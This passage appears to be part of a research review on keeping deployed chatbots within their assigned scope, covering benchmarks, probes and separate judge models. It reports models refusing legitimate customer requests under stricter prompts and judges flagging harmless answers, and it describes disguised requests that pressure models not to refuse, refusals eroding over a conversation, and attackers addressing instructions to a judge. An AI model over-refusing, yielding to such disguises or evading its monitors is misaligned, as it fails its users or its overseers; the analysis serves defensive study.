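The test had several weaknesses that make the failure of prompting hard to interpret. Its multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 33% on science questions answers them only slightly better than chance, and it may be no better at recognising which field they belong to.

The researchers added a fifth option, "E", for refusal, and recorded the model's choice as whichever of the five letters had the highest probability as the next token. A model that follows an instruction to refuse might put most of its probability on "I" or "Sorry", the start of an ordinary refusal. The test would ignore those tokens and record the most probable letter, so the plain refusal prompt's score may somewhat understate how well it worked. This problem should not affect the classify-first versions if, as the description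 implies, the refusal followed automatically from the verdict.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of refusal. When a model refuses a question it would have got wrong, its score doesn't change, so for a model with 33% accuracy, about two out of three refusals have no effect on the score. A fall in accuracy on all subjects could mean that the model refused more or that the longer prompt made its answers worse, and these problems need different fixes. Counting the refusals in each group would have given the in-scope acceptance rate and the out-of-scope refusal rate directly.

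Finally, the methods had different information. The probe was trained on questions from the same benchmark as the test, with their subject labels, while the prompts had no examples. Delcourt and colleagues also tried a form of fine-tuning, which reduced the 1B model's accuracy by a little over 5% on non-science questions and by less than 1% on science. But its training data were biology texts and a general collection of documents, not exam questions. The ranking of the three approaches partly reflects how closely each one's data resembled the test.

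### Questions that a document cannot answer

What a model should answer can also depend on a document. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds a relevant document and gives it to the model along with the user's question. A bank's assistant might receive a page about overdraft fees and a question about whether students are exempt. The question is on topic, but if the page doesn't mention students, the assistant should say so instead of inventing a rule.

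Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, built a test of such questions from 2,000 news articles published in 2024. A model listed each article's main claims. The researchers then hid some of the claims and had the model guess the missing ones without seeing the article. They kept the guesses that the article did not support and turned them into questions. One question was why an American football team had chosen a certain player in 2020, which its article did not discuss. People checked a sample of 216 questions and found that 95% of the labels were right.

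Six models then answered about 10,000 of the out-of-scope questions under three prompts. The basic prompt told the model to answer from the document. The second added an example document with two questions and suitable responses. The third told the model to reason step by step. A judge model counted a response as correct only if it made clear that the document lacked the answer and never tried to answer the question. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

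| Model | Basic prompt | Two examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9 | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

Both additions helped every model. The two 70B models did 5 and 10 points better with the step-by-step prompt than with the examples. For the smaller Llama and Mistral models and GPT-3.5, the difference was under 4 points, with some doing better with the step-by-step prompt and others with the examples. Peng and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from being asked to reason.

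However, the step-by-step prompt also told the model to "state explicitly that the question cannot be answered" when that was the case, and the basic prompt did not. GPT-3.5's jump from 14% to 61% may come largely from being allowed to decline, since two examples of how to respond had almost the same effect. The experiment did not test the explicit instruction without the reasoning, so it cannot separate their effects. The 70B models did better with the step-by-step prompt than with examples, which is stronger evidence for reasoning, but that difference could also come from stating the rule instead of demonstrating it.

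This comparison also does not show how often the prompts made the models decline questions that the document answered. The collection includes almost 9,000 such questions, but the results for the three prompts cover only the out-of-scope ones.

Accuracy also varied by subject. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 82% of questions about sport correctly and 60% of those about science. With the step-by-step prompt, it answered 95% and 89% correctly. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to science articles leaving premises unstated, so that a reader needs outside knowledge to tell what the text supports. Pages about financial products may present the same difficulty.

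### Information that the reply does not use

Peng and colleagues also compared two ways of detecting out-of-scope questions. They asked the model directly, and they trained a small classifier on the model's activations at an unused token placed after the document and question. The classifier was more accurate than the model's stated verdict for all three models whose activations they could read. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B did when asked directly.

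The result suggests that a small model can hold enough information to recognise an out-of-scope question and still give the wrong verdict. But the classifier was trained on about 15,000 labelled questions made in the same way as the test questions. The direct prompt also had the model check only whether the user had mentioned people, places or other things absent from the document. A question can mention only things that appear in the document and still have no answer there. Some of the classifier's advantage therefore comes from being trained on examples of what the researchers meant by "out of scope".

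Probes also have difficulty with fine boundaries. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They set the threshold using only legitimate requests, so that the probe would reject no more than a chosen share of them. As long as future requests resemble those used to set the threshold, the deployer can directly control the rate of false refusals, which a sentence in a system prompt doesn't allow.

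When travel questions were in scope and banking questions were not, the probe rejected 94% of the banking questions in the detailed analysis. It did far worse on 77 kinds of request from bank customers, 38 in scope and 39 out of scope, where it rejected only 4% of the out-of-scope requests and ranked requests slightly worse than chance. In another comparison, on Llama 2 7B, the same kind of probe ranked a randomly chosen out-of-scope banking request above an in-scope one 96% of the time. The results probably differ because a linear probe learns one direction that separates the examples it has seen, so its performance depends on how well the out-of-scope examples used in training match those in the test.

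Li and colleagues also had a model paraphrase legitimate banking requests without changing their meaning. The linear probe rejected 13% of the paraphrased requests, and a probe that measured how far a request lay from typical ones rejected all of them. A probe could therefore block a customer with an ordinary problem and an unusual way of writing, so a bank that trains one needs examples from many kinds of customer.

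Prompts and probes can also work together. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a finding by Tillman and Mossing that a probe monitors unfamiliar inputs better if the model first reads an instruction describing the task. It examines whether the benefit comes from the demand for a classification or the particular criterion named. The software adds the instruction after the user's message and removes it once the probe has taken its reading, so it doesn't affect the answer. The deployer still states the boundary in words but does not rely on the model to report its verdict.

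Probes also cost less to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models classified text better than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain, although the margins of error were wide. But as noted earlier, a bank that rents its model can seldom use a probe.

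Some researchers want to limit what the model can compute, so that the boundary does not depend on a verdict. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) apply the security principle of least privilege, under which each request gets only the access it needs. Their method restricts part of the network's internal computation for one request and can restore it for the next. They report that it suppressed chosen abilities with limited damage to others. A bank would still need a policy for which abilities each request should have.

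### What small models can tell us about current ones

The refusal rates in these studies are poor estimates for a current assistant because the models are old. Yunis and colleagues published the final version of their study in March 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the larger 70B models in ELOQ are also from 2024. Within the Llama family, Yunis and colleagues found that results generally improved from 1 to 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues found that larger models gave more accurate verdicts when asked directly. Both trends suggest that a current large model would follow a scope prompt more closely, but tests on larger models, discussed next, are needed to show by how much.

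Model makers have also changed how they train models to treat system prompts. Yunis and colleagues put their prompt before each request, and a printed example shows the two as one continuous text. A model trained to prioritize a separate system message might respond differently if the same prompt were placed there.

The problems with the alternatives may outlast the weakness of the prompt. Examples to reject will cover only some of the irrelevant requests that customers could send, however large the model is, and a larger model may or may not generalise better from them. The advantage of probes over stated verdicts is less certain. A probe adds less if the model can reliably say whether a question belongs to banking, and Peng and colleagues could not compare the two methods on their largest models because they lacked the computing power or the access.

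The requests were also simpler than those a deployed assistant receives. Most were self-contained benchmark tasks in one category. A bank customer might ask in one message why a card payment in Lisbon failed and which restaurants nearby take cash. The assistant should answer the first question and decline the second, but these experiments gave each request a single label, accept or reject.

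## How well do larger models keep to an assigned role, and do extra instructions help?

When a request is plainly out of scope, larger models keep to an assigned role much better than the small ones described so far. But many of them answer the same request if someone rewords it to look like part of the job. The fullest evidence comes from *OffTopicEval*, which tested 20 open models and six closed ones, using system prompts far more detailed than the two sentences Yunis and colleagues used.

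### Twenty-one roles and 3,351 exam questions

The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a travel booking assistant, a medical appointment scheduler and BankHelper, which answers questions about checking balances, activating cards and general banking. BankHelper's prompt is about a page long. It describes the role, lists allowed and forbidden behaviour, warns against attempts to override the rules, supplies a fixed sentence for refusals, gives four sample exchanges and ends with a summary.

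GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each role, and three people checked that every question fit its role. All 21 assistants received the same 3,351 out-of-scope questions, which are short multiple-choice items from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from anatomy to world religions.

The benchmark also includes a disguised version of each exam question for each role, for a total of 70,371 disguised out-of-scope requests per language. Llama 3.3 70B reworded the questions to look like part of the assistant's task. One original question is to write "8 and 2 over 4" as an improper fraction. In the disguised version, the appointment scheduler is asked to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" as an improper fraction for a compliance audit, and it answers 17/2.

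The rewording disguised the requests and also pressured the assistant not to refuse them. Llama's instructions were to forbid refusals explicitly, for instance by claiming that they "break the workflow audit". A disguised request is therefore closer to a jailbreak than to a customer's honest mistake about what the assistant is for.

A judge model rated 98.55% of the disguised requests as keeping the content of the original question. But when five models answered both versions, their accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. They gave the same answer to both versions only 73% to 77% of the time, so a user who gets past BankHelper this way also gets a less reliable answer.

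To combine the two kinds of error into one score, let A be the in-scope acceptance rate and R the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised requests. The score S is their harmonic mean:

S = 2AR / (A + R)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A model that answers everything has an A of 100 and an R of 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

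### Plain and disguised requests

The table shows results in English for the six closed models and seven of the open ones. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Disguised out-of-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.04 |
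| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.05 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.33 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.30 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.93 |
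| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.84 |

The twelve open models in the main comparison refused an average of 70% of plain out-of-scope requests but only 26% of disguised ones. Size helped mainly with the plain requests. Llama 3.3 70B refused far more of them than Llama 3.1 8B, but both refused less than 5% of the disguised ones. Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen-3 8B scored 79.28, slightly more than the 235B version, because it refused 46% of the disguised requests.

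Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both plain and disguised out-of-scope requests while accepting nearly all legitimate ones. GPT-5 did as well on plain requests but answered more than a third of the disguised ones. The researchers caution that a high score does not prove a model safe. They got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question outside the assigned role by using a further rewording, whose details they withheld.

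Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain exam questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones. The pressure in the disguised requests may explain the difference, since a model could treat an off-topic exam question as harmless but still take an order not to refuse as a sign of manipulation.

The researchers repeated the test on the open models in Chinese and Hindi. Disguising a request lowered the average refusal rate by 43.9 points in English, 30.9 in Chinese and 25.4 in Hindi. The smaller drop in Hindi does not necessarily mean that the models understood their roles better in that language. The researchers translated the English disguises instead of writing new ones, which may have made them less convincing, and some models refused more in general. Mistral 24B, for example, accepted 73% of legitimate questions in English and 49% in Hindi.

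Some of the printed scores for these languages also don't match the benchmark's formula. Gemma-3 12B's score in Chinese is printed as 13.90, which the researchers describe as a collapse, but applying the formula to its three rates gives about 39, almost the same as its score in English.

### Which parts of the system prompt matter

The researchers tested five models, adding one part of the system prompt at a time. With only the opening description of the role, Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plain out-of-scope requests. Adding the details of the role and the allowed behaviour hardly changed this rate, but the list of forbidden behaviour raised it to 33%. The next part raised it to 73%. Judging by the order of the BankHelper prompt, this part was probably the rules against manipulation, which include an instruction to stay strictly within the assistant's scope. The fixed refusal sentence raised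 the rate to 85%, but adding the sample exchanges and the summary lowered it to 71%.

A bank might therefore gain more from telling the model how to handle off-topic requests than from listing more forbidden topics. However, the experiment tried the parts of the prompt in only one order, so the same part might have had a different effect in another position.

The longer prompts also made some models accept fewer legitimate requests. With the first part alone, Mistral 24B refused 7% of disguised requests and accepted 91% of legitimate ones. With six parts, it refused 84% of disguised requests but accepted only 78% of legitimate ones. With all eight, those figures fell to 77% and 72%. The researchers write that prompt length had little influence on legitimate requests, which is true of Llama 3.3 70B but not of Mistral.

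### The effect of one successful disguise

A user who gets one out-of-scope answer can get more in the same conversation. The researchers tested this on the human resources assistant by first sending each model a disguised request that it was likely to accept, then a new request, either plain or disguised. The table gives the percentage of new requests that the models refused.

| Model | Plain, before | Plain, after | Disguised, before | Disguised, after |
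|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 53.0 | 68.9 | 2.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6 | 58.7 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9 | 80.6 | 94.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7 | 99.1 | 74.2 | 23.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9 | 99.3 | 92.9 | 29.2 |

A likely reason is that the conversation now contains an example of the assistant answering such a question. Earlier legitimate questions can also weaken refusals. In a separate test with BankHelper, the researchers asked several legitimate questions before the out-of-scope one. For plain out-of-scope requests, this changed only 3% to 6% of the outcomes for Gemma and Mistral and none for Qwen-3. For disguised requests, Gemma complied much more often as the number of legitimate questions grew, Llama and Phi-4 complied moderately more often, and Qwen-3 changed little.

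The human resources role seems to have been unusually easy to defend. Llama 3.3 70B refused 69% of the disguised requests in that role, compared with an average of 4% over all 21 roles. If the settings were the same in both tests, the model refused an average of about 1% in the other twenty roles, so in most roles its refusal rate could hardly have fallen further.

### Two instructions after the user's message

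The researchers suspected that an out-of-scope request weakens the system prompt's influence because the request comes immediately before the answer. They therefore had the software add another instruction after the user's message, and tested two versions.

The first, P-ground, tells the model to "forget about the above text and focus on system prompt". It works much like the second half of the self-reminder but refers the model to its role rather than to general responsibility. The second, Q-ground, tells the model to write the closest minimal version of the user's question before deciding whether to answer. For the disguised fraction, the model might write "What is 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction?", which has nothing to do with medical appointments. Q-ground therefore resembles intention analysis done in a single turn.

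Both instructions also require the model to start its answer with "[Yes]" if it will respond or "[No]" if it will refuse, and Q-ground asks for a one-sentence explanation too. Part of any improvement could come from this forced decision rather than from the reminder or the restated question. The researchers did not test the decision on its own.

The next table gives the scores in English. It also gives d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, calculated from each model's refusal rates for disguised and legitimate requests.

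| Model | Score: no addition | Score: Q-ground | Score: P-ground | d′: no addition | d′: Q-ground | d′: P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.93 | 77.25 | 94.99 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.10 | 83.20 | 91.86 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 79.96 | 84.64 | 88.66 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.30 | 88.57 | 86.80 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.78 | 57.50 | 51.19 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
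| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 92.17 | 91.89 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 83.57 | 71.44 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

P-ground worked best on Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose by 41 points. The model's refusal rate for disguised requests rose from 4.21% to 85.43%, while its acceptance rate for legitimate ones fell only from 99.62% to 98.29%. The large rise in d′ means it became much better at telling the two apart.

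The same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite worse. Its refusal rate rose from 37.32% to 93.81% for disguised requests and from 98.86% to 100% for plain ones, so R rose from 68.09 to 96.91. But A, the acceptance rate, fell from 96.67% to 56.57%. The score therefore fell from 79.90 to 2 × 56.57 × 96.91 / (56.57 + 96.91) = 71.44.

That eight-point drop understates the harm in a typical deployment, because the harmonic mean gives A and R equal weight however rare out-of-scope requests are. If the bank received 1,000 messages, of which 950 were legitimate and 50 were disguised out-of-scope requests, Flash-Lite without P-ground would refuse about 32 legitimate messages and answer 31 disguised ones. With P-ground, it would refuse about 413 legitimate messages and answer three disguised ones.

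GPT-5 gained about three points from either instruction, mostly by becoming slightly more inclined to refuse. That was still a good trade, because Q-ground raised its refusal of disguised requests from 63% to 75% and lowered its acceptance of legitimate ones by less than a point. (In the text of the paper, the researchers credit P-ground with the best scores for GPT-5 and Flash-Lite, but their table gives those scores to Q-ground.)

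The rise in d′ for four of the open models differs from Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that more explicit system prompts hardly changed discrimination. The explanation suggested earlier for jailbreaks could account for both findings. If a disguise suppresses a distinction that the model can already make, an instruction after the disguise can restore it. GPT-5 already separated disguised from legitimate requests fairly well, so there was less to restore.

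The effect of P-ground also depends on the language. It slightly raised Mistral 24B's acceptance of legitimate questions in English but cut it from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. Llama 3.3 70B still accepted more than 90% of them in all three languages. A bank that serves customers in several languages would have to test the instruction in each one.

The researchers had less success with fine-tuning. They trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten roles, and Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 63.78 to 58.20 while Qwen-3 4B's fell from 50.92 to 8.89. Both models accepted more legitimate requests but refused far fewer plain out-of-scope ones. The researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. It raised the scores of three models by 3 to 17 points in two roles, but only after they searched for the best layer and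 strength for each combination of model and role. Like a probe, it requires access to the model's internals.

### Does thinking help a model keep to its role?

*OffTopicEval* compared Qwen-3 models with and without a thinking mode. Excluding the 235B model, which was tested only without thinking, the average English score was 55.28 without thinking and 44.17 with it. The paper's average of 58.09 without thinking includes the 235B model. The researchers suggest that a chain of thought makes a model more likely to justify and accept an adversarial request.

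The seven remaining pairs also mix two kinds of comparison. Five pairs use the same model with thinking switched on and off. The 30B and 4B pairs each use two separately trained models, one built to think and one to answer directly.

| Size | Comparison | Score without thinking | Score with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Same model | 71.61 | 34.17 |
| 14B | Same model | 71.89 | 49.39 |
| 8B | Same model | 79.28 | 42.12 |
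| 1.7B | Same model | 17.40 | 3.80 |
| 0.6B | Same model | 30.78 | 12.31 |
| 30B | Separate models | 65.10 | 88.64 |
| 4B | Separate models | 50.92 | 78.74 |

Turning thinking on lowered the score of every model where it could be switched on and off, and their average fell from 54.19 to 28.36. But both separately trained thinking models did much better than their non-thinking counterparts. Their training may have taught them to check the system prompt in their chain of thought, but the models in each pair could differ in many other ways, so the gain may not come from the reasoning.

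Vulnerability to adversarial requests cannot fully explain the five declines, because Qwen-3 32B's refusal rate fell from 97% to 38% on plain exam questions, which contain nothing adversarial. The model also accepted slightly fewer legitimate questions, so it had not simply become more willing to answer.

A general failure to follow instructions is also unlikely. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) switched thinking on and off in Qwen-3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on instructions about the form of an answer. The share of prompts they passed fell by at most 3.5 percentage points, although 10% to 20% of prompts changed between pass and fail. A model asked an exam question may spend its chain of thought solving it and not return to the question of scope.

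Thinking had mixed effects in tests of other models. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), which studied conflicting instructions, thinking made four of five Qwen-3 sizes follow the system message more often, but made five of seven sizes of the newer Qwen 3.5 follow it less often. The sampling settings changed along with the thinking mode, so they may have contributed. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), which tested system messages in tasks with images, thinking improved adherence for GPT-5.4 models but often reduced it for Claude models, especially when the user's request conflicted with the system message. To know whether thinking will help, a deployer has to test the specific model and role with and without it.

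### Prohibited requests close to the job

A bank's customers are less likely to ask an exam question about anatomy than to ask for something related to the bank's business but against its rules, such as advice on which shares to buy. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such requests with 5,920 questions for eight simulated organisations. Each system prompt set out what the assistant could and could not do. For instance, the financial company's assistant could explain the rates on the company's own products but could not recommend investments.

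The models enforced the prohibitions very poorly. With its reasoning set to a minimum, GPT-5 correctly handled 99.8% of straightforward legitimate requests but only 13.0% of straightforward prohibited ones. The figures were 99.2% and 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 98.0% and 22.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. When Choi and colleagues disguised the prohibited requests, for example as hypothetical scenarios or analogies, GPT-5 handled only 3.3% correctly. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each refused at least 98% of plain exam questions in *OffTopicEval*.

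The scoring explains some of this difference. Choi and colleagues counted a reply to a prohibited request as correct only if it contained an explicit refusal and broke none of the rules, so a reply that politely sent the customer to a financial adviser could fail. But many of the failures were real. When closed models mishandled a disguised request, 61% to 65% of the replies contained a refusal but then supplied the prohibited content. The keyword searches used in some of the earlier studies would count those replies as successes.

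Choi and colleagues also tried to strengthen the system prompt by adding an instruction to "immediately refuse to answer" prohibited requests, together with examples of refusals. They tested five models on two kinds of prohibited request and describe the result as a small improvement, but three of the ten scores in their table rose, none by much more than a point, and the other seven fell.

Eight worked examples in the prompt had a larger effect on some models. With them, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly handled 34% of disguised prohibited requests, up from 20%, but its score on legitimate requests that looked prohibited fell from 93% to 87%. A small separate model that screened requests was stricter still. With it, the five systems correctly handled about 97% of straightforward prohibited requests and 54% to 61% of disguised ones, but only 35% to 38% of legitimate requests that looked prohibited.

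Two differences may explain why these results look inconsistent with the large gains from P-ground. First, P-ground comes after the user's message and forces a decision, whereas Choi and colleagues strengthened the system prompt itself. Second, the requests require different kinds of judgment. A model that recognises an anatomy question can easily tell that the question is not about banking, but the line between explaining an investment product and recommending it can be hard to draw. Running P-ground on the requests from *Compass* would help show which difference matters more.

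Fine-tuning worked better here than in *OffTopicEval*. Choi and colleagues trained models on seven of the organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telecoms company. The share of disguised prohibited requests that the models handled correctly rose from 0% to at least 60%, and they handled legitimate requests almost as well as before.

### Mixed requests and newer models

A single message can also contain both a legitimate request and one that the assistant should decline, as when the customer in the earlier example asks about a failed card payment and nearby restaurants. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 900 requests that each involved at least two of an organisation's rules. For each request, they specified what the reply had to include and avoid.

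Five of the models also received versions that involved only one rule. They made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of these, compared with 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined requests. The 364 requests in which the assistant should answer one part and leave out another are the most relevant to scope. GPT-5.5 mishandled 13% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21% and DeepSeek V3.2 46%. When a model failed any combined request, it had usually satisfied one side of the specification and missed the other.

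The low error rates on single rules differ sharply from the results of Choi and colleagues. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but some of the single-rule requests were permitted, and a reply could pass without an explicit refusal if it avoided the prohibited content. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot establish how much models improved between them.

The rates for combined requests also don't predict how often an ordinary customer would get a bad reply, because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose particular failures. When they had a model write requests from the rules alone, the error rate in a smaller test was 4%, compared with 32% for their full method. But their judge model missed 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rates on these requests are probably higher. Among 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one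 rule, and these were about three times as likely to lead to an error.

In *ScopeBench* (2026), "scope" also means the set of computers that an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, may attack during an authorised security test. The researchers had to examine every action, because an agent can break into a forbidden computer and still fail at its task. In this pilot study of eight models, some with very similar abilities differed considerably in how well they stayed within scope.

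Deployed assistants show the same weaknesses. Liu and colleagues sent 30 of their combined requests to each of three US city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 replies incorrect. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, the software company Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after a user got the retailer's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

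## Is a separate call that judges the request or the answer more reliable?

Reminders and intention prompts leave the jailbreak in the model's context when it makes its judgment. A deployer can instead get a verdict from a separate call that contains only a question and the text to judge, such as the bank assistant's draft reply. The judge may be a second instance of the model that wrote the reply (the author) or a different model.

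An answer that opens with "Absolutely!" tends to continue in the same direction, and a separate call removes this influence because the judge starts without that opening. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a related effect. Models usually gave a dangerous action a high risk score in a fresh context, but they were more lenient towards an action they had just produced themselves. The leniency was weaker when another model or a person had produced the action.

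### An early test and a harder one

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They put each answer into a new prompt that asked whether it contained harmful content and required a yes or no. Each model judged both models' answers, with the question either before or after the text. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers the judge caught and the percentage of benign answers it wrongly flagged (false alarms).

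| Judge | Author | Question first: caught | Question first: false alarms | Question last: caught | Question last: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96 | 42 | 98 | 9 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 38 |

When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even a reply about how to open a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end raised its d′ on its own answers from about 2.0 to 3.4, so it became better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, not just more lenient.

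The test was fairly easy. Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, which left out borderline cases. They also read the verdicts themselves, because Llama 2 sometimes didn't follow the required format. A bank's software would have to interpret such replies automatically.

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) got much worse results from weaker judges in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. They sent two small open models 150 harmful requests, each with an automatically optimised string of characters attached, and 150 ordinary search queries. Without a defence, Vicuna 7B answered 98.7% of the harmful requests and 99.3% of the ordinary ones. When it judged its own answers, those rates fell to 22.7% and 68.7%. For Guanaco 7B, the rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 52.0%, and the rate for ordinary ones fell from 95.3% to 41.3%.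 Guanaco blocked about 46% of its harmful answers and 57% of its ordinary ones, which is worse than deciding at random. Sometimes the judges continued the text they were supposed to assess. Classify-first prompts for scope had also failed on small models, so a separate call doesn't help much if the model can't make the judgement it is asked for.

GPT-3.5 did better as the judge. It cut the harmful compliance rate to 8.0% for Vicuna and 8.7% for Guanaco, but it also withheld 8% to 9% of the good answers. Phute and colleagues, by contrast, had recorded no false alarms from the same model.

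Cao and colleagues were proposing a rival method, which makes up to 20 copies of the request, deletes a random 30% of each, and refuses if more than a fifth of the copies trigger a refusal. It blocked about as many attacks as the GPT-3.5 judge and answered more of the ordinary queries. It added 3.9 seconds to Vicuna's usual response time of 21.0 seconds, whereas self-judging added 49.0. A verdict of a few words should not take more than twice as long as the answer, so Vicuna was probably writing much more than a verdict.

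A later comparison, *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), reports better results for checking the finished answer. With this check, an average of 25% of jailbreaks succeeded on one model and 7% on another, compared with 50% and 25% with the self-reminder. On the first model, however, 86% of the requests rewritten as programming tasks still got through.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the bank's assistant writes 100,000 answers, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. A judge with Llama 2's better figures, 98% detection and 9% false alarms, would flag

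100 × 0.98 = 98 harmful answers

99,900 × 0.09 = 8,991 benign answers

That makes 9,089 flagged answers, of which about 1.1% are harmful. If the software blocks whatever the judge flags, it withholds about 92 good answers for each harmful one. The false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1% for even half of the flagged answers to be harmful.

GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on 50 benign answers, but that sample is too small to establish a rate that low. A judge with a true false alarm rate of 6% would raise none on 50 benign answers about 4.5% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the result is compatible with any rate up to about 6%. At 6%, the bank would lose almost 6,000 good answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 benign answers with no false alarms.

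The bank could send flagged answers to a second judge. If that judge had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, it would confirm 96 of the 98 harmful answers and clear all but 809 of the good ones. But if it made exactly the same mistakes, it would clear none of the good answers.

### A second model alongside the first

Judging a finished answer makes the user wait. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead has the judge read the request while another model answers it. The system holds back the answer until the judge returns "No", meaning no problem, and otherwise sends a refusal that names the harmful part.

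They wrote two prompts for the judge. The direct prompt tells it to copy out any part of the request that might violate its safety policies. The intent prompt tells it to summarise the request's true purpose in one sentence and then judge that summary. This is similar to intention analysis, but it happens in a separate call.

The better prompt depended on the model. When judging with the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 missed 98.2% of one large collection of hand-written jailbreaks, although it answered only 25.6% of them when responding without a judge. With the intent prompt, it missed 1.5%. Across ten kinds of attack, adding a GPT-3.5 judge with the intent prompt cut the average share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 complied with from 65.5% to 23.6%. GPT-4's average fell from 31.5% to 5.0% with the direct prompt and to 9.4% with the intent prompt. On 805 ordinary requests, the direct prompt lowered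 GPT-4's answer rate from 97.3% to 94.6%, while the intent prompt barely changed it.

In three of the four combinations of model and prompt, more than 95% of ordinary requests took no longer with the judge than without it. But Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the time until the whole answer was ready. A customer who watches the reply appear word by word must wait for the judge before seeing the first word, and the bank pays for the second call even when it adds no delay.

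To reduce that cost, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on GPT-4's verdicts for about 39,000 prompts. These small judges matched the GPT-4 judge and added an average of at most 0.01 seconds to ordinary requests. They beat seven other defences in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and protected model.

A judge that reads only the request misses any harm that appears only in the answer. It also reads any jailbreak in the request, so an attacker can include instructions for the judge. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that their trained judges withstood such attempts in their tests.

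### A tag instead of a second call

A model can also learn to review each of its answers. In *Self-Guard*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to end each response with the tag "[harmful]" or "[harmless]", which software can read before it releases the text. This adds a few tokens to the response but doesn't require a second call. The researchers report that the method defended effectively against jailbreaks without reducing the model's performance.

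The method lacks two advantages of a separate judge. It requires fine-tuning, so a bank that rents its model cannot add it. The model also writes the tag while the jailbreak and the answer it just wrote are still in its context. *Self-Attribution Bias* found models most lenient in this situation, though training may counteract that.

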